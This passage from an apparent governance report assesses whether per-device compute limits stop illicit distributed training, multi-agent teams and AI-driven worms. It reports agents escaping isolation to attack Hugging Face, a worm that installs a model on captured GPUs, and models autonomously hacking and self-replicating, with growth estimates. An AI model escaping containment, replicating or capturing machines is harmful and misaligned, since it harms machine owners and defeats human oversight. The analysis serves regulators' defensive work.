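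These losses matter most for large runs. Going from 10^25 FLOP to GPT-4's total triples the hardware cost but raises the equivalent compute by only about a fifth. Someone who spent $3.8 billion on the largest network would get a model about as good as GPT-4. So the node limit does almost nothing to prevent a run of 10^24 FLOP, and it makes frontier models extremely expensive but doesn't rule them out.

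The result also depends on bandwidth. According to Rahman, a total of 10^25 FLOP takes $13 million of hardware with links of 1 gigabit a second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. The price rises steeply at the lowest bandwidth because the nodes have to share copies of the model, which takes over 3,000 nodes. These prices are for equal FLOP, but the 10-megabit network would train a larger and better-balanced model than the 100-megabit one.

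### What a memory limit adds

The original draft counted only processing speed, so a cluster of older chips could stay below the registration threshold even if it had far more memory than 16 H100s. Fifty of Nvidia's A100s, for example, are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory. MIRI has since amended the draft so that a cluster also has to register if its memory exceeds 1,280 GB.

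Rahman estimates that this amendment reduces the largest model an unregistered node can train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. The operator would need five times as many nodes for an equally good model, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50 per cent more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post about the same research, says that the amendment "nearly doubles" the cost of frontier-scale training. A wealthy company could still afford 10^25 FLOP at twice the cost. The amendment does not affect the cheapest route to 10^24 FLOP, which uses two nodes of 16 H100s each, because those nodes are exactly at the memory threshold.

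The owners of Covenant-72B's nodes would have had to register them under either version, because each node had at least eight Nvidia B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents.

The simulation's main weakness is how far it goes beyond the evidence. Rahman fitted its efficiency factors to experiments that used models with at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The 10^24 FLOP result is the most secure, since it needs only two copies of a model slightly larger than Covenant-72B. The 10^25 FLOP result needs about twice as many copies as the experiments covered. At 10^26 FLOP, the cost estimate could be far too high or far too low. Rahman reports, for example, that cautious assumptions about sharing a model among eight nodes would halve the equivalent compute of a 2,000-node network.

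### A limit of one graphics card per node

A much stricter limit might allow each node only one gaming card, rated at 80 trillion FLOP/s with 24 GB of memory. Matching the speed of 16 H100s would then take about 200 cards, which is a manageable number. Memory is the bigger obstacle, because at 14 bytes per weight, one card can train a model of only 1.7 billion weights. Using 10^24 FLOP on a model that small would require training it on nearly 100 trillion tokens, several times more text than the developers of even the largest runs in Rahman's tables would be likely to find.

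The cards therefore have to share each copy of the model. Pluralis does this with a pipeline, much like the chain of phones. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pluralis-8B run, which divided the model's layers into seven stages, with many cards holding the same stage. A coordinating program sends each batch through one card per stage, then back through the same stages so each card can compute corrections for its own layers. Cards with the same stage periodically average a small part of their weights in the background.

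Ordinary training would send far too much data between the stages. Snewin gives an example from the earlier Node0 run in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. A stage's output for one text of about 4,000 tokens is 67 MB, which takes 5 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second. One pass through 32 stages would take about three minutes, and training needs hundreds of thousands of passes. Pluralis built its model so that the layers pass each other a much shorter list of numbers, which cut the time per link to 0.05 seconds.

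The Pluralis-8B training run lasted 40 days, while nodes left 607 times and others took their place. It was 63 per cent as efficient as a cluster of H100s, and the finished model was nearly as good as one trained in a data centre. The network processed about 170,000 tokens a second, which is about 9 × 10^15 useful FLOP/s, or what 22 H100s deliver at 40 per cent of their rated speed. At this pace, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take more than three and a half years. A network ten times as large could do it in just over four months if it stayed as efficient.

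The fleet would also need a larger model to make good use of that compute. If each card held as many weights as in Pluralis-8B, a model with 91 billion weights would need about 74 stages, compared with seven for Pluralis-8B. No run in the table has close to that many stages, so the losses are unknown. Phones would need even longer chains, with about 160 phones of 8 GB each for every copy of the model.

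Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to save memory. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes having different nodes train different experts, so no node has to train the whole model. Consumer cards can also handle the arithmetic. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2026) reports using about half of such cards' rated speed for training, a share comparable to that of systems built on much more expensive chips.

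An assessor can use these figures to make a rough estimate for a particular fleet. For example, a company might have 1,000 workstations, each with one gaming card that is free half the time and reaches 30 per cent of its rated speed. In 100 days the cards would perform about 10^23 FLOP. If seven cards share each copy of the model, there are about 140 copies. Epoch AI's rule is to divide the total by 1.5 for every eightfold increase in copies, which leaves about 4 × 10^22 FLOP before any loss from the pipeline. That is enough to repeat the training of Pluralis-8B, but only a twenty-fifth of the treaty's limit for new models.

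### Adapting an existing model

The fleet might not have to train a model from scratch, because changing a published model's behaviour or teaching it a new skill takes much less compute than the original training. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a way to do this on consumer graphics cards connected over the internet. The method matched the quality of training without compression and processed text more than 40 times as fast.

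Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, is especially easy to divide among devices. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the work is producing the attempts, which devices can do separately. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used over 800 nodes to improve a 32-billion-weight model this way, and producing the attempts took four times as much compute as the training itself.

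The devices producing attempts only have to run the model, so a memory limit hinders them much less than it hinders training. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run in which fourteen consumer Macs produced all the attempts over ordinary internet connections. The training still ran on an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip that a one-card limit would exclude. An operator who has or can rent one such machine could leave the rest of the work to the fleet.

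## Check whether many weak agents add up to a strong one

A fleet that can't borrow, run or train a large model still has a small model on each device, and those models can work together. The agents exchange only text, such as instructions, drafts and votes, so even a slow link is enough. How much they gain from working together depends on the task. A thousand weak agents are good at guessing a password, because only one guess has to be right and they can see whether it worked. They are much worse at writing a long legal argument, because each part depends on the ones before it and a weak agent can't easily tell a good draft from a bad one.

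### The arithmetic for independent agents

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability p of being right, the attempts are independent, and a reliable check can recognise a right answer. The probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 per cent, at least one of 500 independent attempts will succeed 99.3 per cent of the time. One agent can make all 500 attempts in turn, or 500 agents can make one each. Without a check on the answers, the fleet would have about five right answers among 500 and no way to identify them.

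When no check exists, the agents can vote. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of N independent voters (N being odd) is right with probability

sum over all k > N/2 of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time, because voting strengthens whichever answer is more common. Open questions are more forgiving. When wrong answers scatter over many possibilities, the right one can win with far less than half the votes.

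The longer a chain of steps, the less likely a fleet is to complete it. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 20 steps in a row only 36 per cent of the time. Extra agents can raise that rate by repeating steps. If three independent agents vote on each step, the chain succeeds 86 per cent of the time. If instead a reliable check catches each failed step and an agent tries it once more, the chain succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

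### How far real small models fall short

These formulas assume that agents make different mistakes, but copies of the same model tend to make the same ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this effect in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, using 13 open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion weights in teams of up to 30 agents that first answered separately.

| Test | One agent is right | At least one of 30 is right |
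|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 29.7% | 47.1% |
| MMLU-Hard (academic exam questions) | 52.4% | 67.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1% | 88.4% |

If an agent had a 34.3 per cent chance of answering each GSM8K question correctly, 30 independent attempts would almost never fail. The actual success rate with 30 attempts is 54.4 per cent, because the 34.3 per cent is an average that includes questions a model nearly always gets right and questions it nearly always gets wrong. Repeated attempts help only with the questions in between.

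Voting captured almost none of even this gain. A vote among five agents was right on 34.1 per cent of the GSM8K questions, no better than one agent, because adding agents makes the vote settle on the model's most common answer. Averaging also did little to improve rough numerical estimates. When the statistician Francis Galton collected fairgoers' guesses of an ox's weight in 1907, the middle guess was within 1 per cent of the truth, because people erred in different directions. But about 87 per cent of the models' squared error came from biases shared by all of a model's answers, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6 per cent.

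Agents did much better when they could see earlier answers and revise their own. Teams of five reached 61.9 per cent on GSM8K after two rounds of revision. But team size hardly affected the gain, which was 26.5 points with one other agent and 26.6 with 29 others. Much of the gain probably came from extra thinking, since the instructions had required agents to answer before explaining. For the same reason, the low starting scores are a poor guide to agents that reason before answering.

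A standard statistical formula shows how quickly shared mistakes use up the value of a team:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between agents, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.5, thirty agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and no number of agents can match more than two. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) estimates a team's effective size from the variety of its answers. When copies of a model with 7 billion weights debated each other, their effective size levelled off at about 1.2 independent agents on two multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on GSM-Hard. On GSM-Hard, thirty agents that revised their answers alone still gave answers as varied as those of about six independent agents.

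A low effective size isn't always bad, since agents that all agree on the right answer also count as one agent. But debate was no more accurate than revising alone, to within 5 points, so the agents gained from reconsidering rather than from one another's ideas. Mixing three families of models raised the ceiling on effective size from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard and from 1.8 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard. But more variety doesn't guarantee better answers. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, mixed teams beat their average member but not their best one on questions with a single right answer. On numerical estimates, a mix of five small models beat each of its members.

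Recognising a right answer can be harder than producing one. Bertalanic and Fortuna (2026), in *An Exact Generate-Transform Decomposition of Small-LLM Team Scaling Across Orchestration Architectures*, tested eight ways of organising up to 30 calls to models of 7 to 9 billion weights, with a final "manager" agent writing the answer. Going from 3 calls to 30 raised school maths scores by up to 17 points, and pairing each proposed answer with a critic worked best there. The best designs gained 4 to 6 points on programming, and no design gained more than about 4 on multiple-choice tests. In one design, the share of programming problems that at least one agent solved rose by 26 points, but the final answers improved by only 6 because the manager discarded many of the working programs. A fleet that could run suitable tests on each program would have kept them.

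A single agent on one device can do as well as a team if it writes more before answering. On the harder short-answer tests, letting one agent write up to ten times as much raised its accuracy by 9.2 points. The best 30-call team gained 8.9 points and used 13.5 times as many tokens as that single agent.

### Teams on longer tasks

Short exam questions are a narrow test of agents, which normally use tools and work through many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six sets of longer tasks. It used commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, so most were far stronger than the models in the previous experiments. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, split among its members.

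The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator handed out the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated one another. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The table gives average success rates.

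| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
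| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

In relative terms, the results range from a gain of 80.8 per cent to a loss of 70 per cent, and the average over all teams is a loss of 0.3 per cent. The largest gain was in financial analysis, where one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and ran out of budget before it had looked widely enough. The largest loss was in Minecraft, where making an item takes three short steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, then spent much of its budget on messages between agents.

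The most quoted figures are for "error amplification", which Kim and colleagues report as 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. After accounting for other differences between the teams, the researchers found that error amplification did not significantly predict success on its own. An orchestrator did catch some kinds of mistake, however. Agents working alone forgot a needed fact in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for centralised teams.

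The best-supported finding is that teams help less when one agent already does well. The dividing line was a single agent's success rate of about 45 per cent, which predicted the outcome in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task from the software and command-line tests. Agents on restricted devices will often be below that line, so they have more room to gain than strong agents. But the command-line results show that being below the line doesn't guarantee that a team will help. The line is a rule of thumb, since the full statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in held-out data.

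For an operator with weak devices, adding one strong model to direct them is a poor substitute for having strong workers, at least on the web-research test. Strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better there than weak workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models.

### Larger teams, mostly of strong models

Most evidence on teams of more than 30 agents comes from models too large for a phone. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs and prove them correct mathematically. The program Lean checked each proof, which gave the agents the reliable check that repeated attempts require. With 16 independent agents per problem and up to 32 turns each, Claude 4.5 Opus solved 74.1 per cent of one set of problems. The success rate kept rising as the researchers increased the budget over several orders of magnitude.

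They also tried dividing each proof into parts for up to 128 agents with eight turns each. This doubled the maximum number of turns, but only Gemini 3 Pro solved more problems (57.7 per cent, compared with 55.6). Claude 4.5 Opus's score fell to 66.7 per cent. A system of up to 512 agents that combined GPT-5 with a specialised proof-writing model solved 40.7 per cent, while 16 independent GPT-5 agents solved 64.6 per cent.

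A specialised model with 7 billion weights scored 20 per cent as a single agent with 64 turns. All the scores include problems that the best run showed to be impossible, which makes the weaker systems look better. The experiment didn't include hundreds of copies of the small model, so it doesn't show how far a fleet of phones could close the gap.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, used teams of 1 to 32 agents to build web applications. Every agent ran Kimi K2, an already strong model. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and then rose, while total tokens rose with every increase in team size. An agent may use fewer tokens because it has less to do. These counts help estimate what a large team would cost to run, but they are not evidence that eight agents can do something one cannot.

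### When many small agents beat one larger one

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) gives a mathematical model of when a team of agents beats a single agent with the whole team's budget at answering a yes-or-no question. An agent's lead over chance is twice its accuracy, minus one, so an agent that is right 52 per cent of the time has a lead of 0.04.

The agents vote in small groups. Each group's result counts as one vote in a group above it, and so on up to a single final vote. The layers are necessary because a model can read only a limited amount at once. If it can read 32,000 tokens and each report takes 500, one central agent can combine at most 64 reports.

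The outcome depends on three measurable quantities:

- γ is the share of an agent's lead that survives being passed on. If the receiver misreads 5 per cent of votes, γ is 0.9.
- ρ is again the correlation between agents. In this model it is the probability that a whole group casts the same vote.
- β describes how quickly a single agent improves with more computing. Its lead grows in proportion to its computing raised to the power β.

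Each layer of voting multiplies a small lead by

α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × g)

where g depends on the size of the groups and is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. If α is above 1, the lead grows from layer to layer until it levels off. If α is 1 or less, every layer weakens the lead, and a deep enough team does no better than tossing a coin.

With groups of five, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, α is 1.53. Four layers combine 625 agents and multiply the lead by about 5.5, so if each agent is right 52 per cent of the time, the final vote is right about 61 per cent of the time. If ρ were 0.9 instead, α would be 0.98, and the final vote would be right slightly less often than a single agent.

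The team's lead grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power s, where

s = log α / log b

and b is the size of a group. While leads are still small, a team can beat one agent with the same budget only if s is greater than β. In the example, s is 0.26. If β is 0.2, a single agent with 625 times the computing would be right about 57 per cent of the time, so the team wins. If β is 0.4, the single agent would be right 76 per cent of the time and the team loses. Counting the cost of messages makes it harder still for the team to win.

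Liu and colleagues also prove that s can never exceed one half in this kind of voting, so using a hundred times as many agents can increase a small lead at most tenfold. If a single agent's lead grows at least as fast as the square root of its computing power, then spreading a growing budget over many voters won't make the lead grow any faster than giving it all to one agent.

A regulator has to read this result differently from an engineer. An engineer with a fixed budget can choose between many small agents and one large one, so the small agents are the better choice only if s is greater than β. Someone running a fleet under a per-device limit may not have that choice. The fleet can still do more than any one device can whenever α is greater than 1, even if the same computing power would achieve more in a single machine.

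The researchers tested the model only on simulated voters that followed its assumptions, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that real agents behave this way. The model also covers only voting, so we can infer little from it about agents that divide up a job or check one another's work with tools.

### The patchwork hypothesis

Voting uses many agents that can all attempt the same task, but a fleet might gain more from agents with different abilities. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of less capable agents. They define AGI as a system that can do any task humans routinely do, and they call the networked version "patchwork AGI".

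The paper's argument starts from the observation that AI models can solve hard scientific problems yet fail at easy ones. Agents fail at different things, partly because developers give them different tools and instructions. Businesses also have little reason to pay for the most capable model when a cheaper specialist is good enough, which encourages further specialisation. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents connect to tools and to one another, so a network could send each part of a job to whichever agent does it best. In the paper's example, one agent finds company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and a fourth manages the others and writes the report.

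General ability could build up gradually as specialists join the network. It could also appear suddenly if somebody introduced a better program for assigning the work, and perhaps nobody would notice at first. It would arrive later if connecting agents took a lot of resources. People might also fill some gaps by doing narrow or physical tasks for a network that sets its own goals.

Kim and colleagues' financial-analysis results are the best evidence here that dividing work this way can help. But copies of the same model handled the different parts, so the gain came from dividing the work rather than combining different abilities. When the researchers mixed models of different strengths on web research, teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Mixed teams without an orchestrator gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger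 members.

Progress in single models also weakens the case. Tomašev and colleagues cite tests in which most models could not complete software tasks that took longer than three hours, but the best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If single models keep improving this quickly, one may reach general ability before any network of weaker ones does. A strict limit on every device, however, would make the patchwork route more important, because it would remove the strong single agent that might otherwise get there first.

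The evidence so far supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that a network can cover more kinds of work than any one member. There is much weaker evidence that a network can solve a problem none of its members could solve alone. Nobody has tested the full hypothesis, which concerns an economy of agents much larger than any of these teams.

### How to judge a fleet by its tasks

When agents can try many solutions to a problem and check each one, the assessor should assume that adding weak agents makes the fleet more capable. Suppose 10,000 phones each write 19 tokens a second for a fifth of the day, and an attempt at a problem takes 2,000 tokens. Together they make about 1.6 million attempts a day. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the fleet has an 81 per cent chance of solving the problem within a day. At half the speed, the chance falls to 56 per cent after one day but reaches 81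 per cent after two.

Testing a single phone can't rule this out. If an agent fails 1,000 times in a row, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3 per cent. Even if the chance were a thousand times lower than that, the fleet would almost certainly succeed within a few days. The true chance may also be zero, in which case no number of phones helps. The assessor can't distinguish these cases with a small test, so they should look at how successes are checked. A fleet can benefit from very unlikely successes when there is a check that identifies them, such as a program's tests, a proof checker or a lock that opens. There is no such check for the quality of a business plan, so extra attempts mostly just produce more plans.

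For work that splits by specialty, the assessor has to test an assembled team, because tests of each agent alone would miss what the team can do. The assessor should pay more attention to a varied fleet than to one of identical phones, especially if its members have different models, sensors or access to accounts. The assessor can start with a small test. Bertalanic and Fortuna used 10 calls to choose among their eight designs, then ran the chosen design with 30, and came within 1.2 points of the best possible choice. Their small models handled only short questions and programs, so an assessor should also try larger teams on the fleet's real work. A fair test compares the team with the best single agent given the same total time.

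A per-device limit is most effective against long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. If a smaller model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and a larger one 99 per cent, the smaller model gets all 20 steps of a chain right 36 per cent of the time and the larger one 82 per cent. Adding phones doesn't speed up the chain, because its steps have to happen in sequence.

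That protection depends on the steps being hard to check. If a program can test each step, the fleet can retry the ones that fail, and allowing three independent attempts per step raises the smaller model's success rate over the whole chain from 36 to 99.8 per cent. The assessor should therefore look for places where the fleet could catch a mistake before continuing. The protection also weakens as small models improve, because raising their accuracy on each step from 95 to 99 per cent would more than double their success rate over the whole chain.

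## Check whether the fleet can take over more machines

In the earlier checks, the fleet was a fixed set of devices. Agents that can break into other people's machines can add them to the fleet, and those machines may be far more powerful than the limit allows. Criminals have captured machines for years without AI, and their networks show what large numbers of weak devices can be used for.

### What botnets gather

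A botnet is a network of machines that run someone else's hidden software and obey that person's commands while their owners keep using them. In 2016 a botnet called Mirai spread through home routers, security cameras, video recorders and printers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports nearly 65,000 infected devices after 20 hours. The number then settled at 200,000 to 300,000 before peaking at 600,000 in late November. By the end of February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

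Even if each device could perform a billion FLOP/s, a generous estimate for a cheap camera of the time, the whole botnet at its peak would have had only 600 trillion FLOP/s, about 60 per cent of a single H100. It still knocked well-defended websites offline by sending them more traffic than they could handle. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* cites a report from the hosting company OVH of attacks above 1 terabit (a million megabits) a second. If 250,000 devices took part, each sent only about 4 megabits a second.

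Botnets have since grown. In March 2026 the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* announced a joint operation with Canada and Germany against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices. Most of the devices were again cameras, video recorders and routers. Some of the botnets' attacks sent about 30 terabits of traffic a second, and Krebs on Security (2026), a news site that Mirai had attacked, says such attacks could knock nearly any target offline.

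The three million devices belonged to separate networks, but if all of them had joined one flood, each would have sent 10 megabits a second. Fewer devices probably took part, each sending more. Ten megabits is about 830 full-sized packets, so a processor that performs a billion operations a second could spend over a million on each packet. A regulator could therefore impose an extremely strict limit on computing power without weakening the flood. Limiting each device's connection speed would work better. At 100 KB a second each, three million devices could send at most 2.4 terabits a second, which is a twelfth of the record but still more than twice the flood that OVH reported.

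The operators also sold access to their captured devices, which buyers used for various crimes, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. Most of a botnet's value comes from its bandwidth, its internet addresses and its access to other people's homes and offices. A criminal can relay traffic through a captured router, for example, and the traffic will seem to come from an ordinary household. A captured camera can supply pictures for blackmail. Mining cryptocurrency is an exception, because it uses the processor. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that later botnets might mine bitcoin on captured storage drives, and a limit on computing power would reduce what those drives could earn.

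Two of the four botnets in the 2026 case infected devices that firewalls normally shield from the internet, so a device behind a firewall isn't necessarily out of reach. The authorities disrupted all four by seizing internet domains and servers that the operators used to control them, but a botnet run by agents might not depend on a few central servers.

### A worm that can reason

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop it by repairing the flaws it uses. An agent could study each machine and adapt its attacks, but it needs a model to do that, and a camera or router is too weak to run one.

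In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, reported a way around this problem in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm around an open-weight model that fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory. When the worm takes over a machine with such a chip, it installs the model there. Copies on weaker machines send their queries to the stronger ones. If a strong machine is overloaded or goes offline, the queries go to another, so defenders can't stop the worm by removing a single machine.

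The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Five of the machines counted as having graphics chips. Each run began with one agent and continued for seven days without human help, and there were 15 runs. On average, the worm:

- correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines
- gained administrator control of 23.1
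- started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network

The copies made further copies, on average through about five generations.

Only 44 per cent of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most failures were due to errors in the code the model wrote. But when one copy failed on a difficult machine, another could try a different approach. An agent can easily tell whether it has gained control of a machine, so a fleet can make up for unreliable attempts by making many of them.

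The main runs simplified one important step. The team had only 30 graphics chips for 15 simultaneous runs, so the five strong machines had none of their own. Instead, all the runs shared the chips from the beginning, an average of two per run. The researchers say that the worm may therefore have spread faster than one that started with a single strong machine, but that the shared chips did not inflate the proportion of machines it reached. The runs also don't show what would happen to a worm that started without a strong machine.

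The team tested the missing step separately, using real chips and giving the agent full control of the target machine in advance. The agent installed the model, started it and launched a working copy of the worm in 22 of 32 attempts. Copying the worm without the model worked in 30 of 32.

The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one deliberate weakness, none had active defences, and each could reach all the others, whereas many companies divide their networks. The 61.8 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how far the worm would spread through a real company. The experiment does show that a model small enough to run on one chip can direct the whole process.

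A separate test suggests that agents with stronger models are much better at taking over machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into vulnerable machines and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. An agent using a model with 27 billion weights, running on a single A100 chip, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from early 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent when it copied the weights of an open model. A fleet could therefore use a frontier model to capture machines and leave open-weight models running on them, which would keep working if the frontier model's provider closed the fleet's account.

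Computing power affects this kind of worm much more than it affects an ordinary botnet. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its small network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Mirai, which didn't use a model, infected 65,000 devices in less than a day. Limiting chip speed would slow the Toronto worm further only if the limit applied to the powerful machines it captured.

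### Amodei's warning and the replies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive warned of a much larger takeover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) a swarm of agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He was describing agents more capable than those of summer 2026 but similarly prone to pursue goals their developers did not intend.

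Amodei based it on an incident at OpenAI that July. Agents taking a hacking test escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, summarises an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack.

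Several security experts doubted the prediction. In the Axios article *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive. The internet consists of many different networks and technologies, and Dhamani asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched and objected to predictions that don't explain each step from the idea to reality. Sabin also notes that the OpenAI agents were tested with their safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, switched off.

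Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, objected that a swarm of agents needs models and chips, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has captured its devices. He called this need "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because the provider of a commercial model can cut the agents off, and an attacker who uses an open-weight model has to pay for computing.

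Others in the same article thought agents could do great damage without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti argued that thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. Damage on this scale has happened before. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, recalls that a faulty update from one security company in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals around the world. An attacker with the same access could cause similar damage without a large botnet.

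Ortutay also quotes two people who disagree about whether agents could find enough hardware. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that current smart models need massive data centres and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure can run them. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, said agents might escape their developer's control by moving to a cloud company's chips. They could pay for the service, or use an account whose owner hadn't noticed them, and then spread by hacking more hardware or finding money.

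The Toronto study weakens the second half of Lee's argument, because the victims pay for the chips the worm runs on. It doesn't affect Thickstun's point about the largest models, because the worm used a much smaller one. Lee's limit therefore constrains an open-weight swarm only to the extent that the agents lack machines they can both get into and use to run a capable model.

### How many machines could run the agents

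Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue and typical prices that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips over four years. Most have at least 80 GB of memory, which is enough to run the worm's model. A larger open model such as DeepSeek-R1 would need at least five of these chips. If owners had installed all the shipped chips in servers of eight, about two million servers could run it.

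So the hardware isn't scarce, even for some very large models. But data-centre owners probably watch these servers more closely than households watch their routers, and agents that wanted to run a frontier model with secret weights would have to steal the weights first. Still, the million-device fleet in the earlier calculation had only about as much usable computing power as 2,000 H100s. Agents could double that by capturing 2,000 similar chips, around one in 10,000 of those shipped.

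For a worm spreading through ordinary homes and offices, the total number of strong machines matters less than how often it finds one. Each strong machine can capture others, and some of those will also be strong. A rough estimate of the growth is

weekly growth in strong machines = c × f × s

Here c is the number of machines that each strong machine helps to capture in a week, f is the share of captured machines that can run the model, and s is the share of those on which the model is successfully installed. In the Toronto runs, s was 0.69 and c was about 10, because about two chips supported the capture of 20 machines in a week. The table also shows a pace ten times slower, because real networks have active defences and fewer easy targets.

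| Share of captured machines that can run the model | Doubling time at the laboratory's pace | Doubling time at a tenth of that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 years | 19 years |
| 1% | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 5% | 2.3 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 15% (as in the Toronto network) | 1 week | 7 weeks |

These times assume that the worm never loses a machine, but owners restart, repair and replace their devices. Mirai fell from 600,000 devices to 100,000 in three months, a net loss of about 13 per cent a week. A worm that lost strong machines at that rate would shrink unless f were above about 2 per cent if it spread at the laboratory's pace, or above 20 per cent if it spread at a tenth of that pace. A worm that captured only cameras and routers would gain no new machines that could run its model, so it could still spread, but only as fast as its original strong machines allowed.

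The same arithmetic can be used to roughly test Amodei's deadline. Suppose a swarm starts with 1,000 strong machines and needs a million within a year. It must double ten times, or about once every five weeks. With losses like Mirai's, f would have to be about 4.5 per cent at the laboratory's pace and 45 per cent at a tenth of it. An f of 4.5 per cent might be possible in a group of poorly defended research networks, but 45 per cent is hard to imagine across the internet as a whole, where so many devices are cameras, routers and cheap phones.

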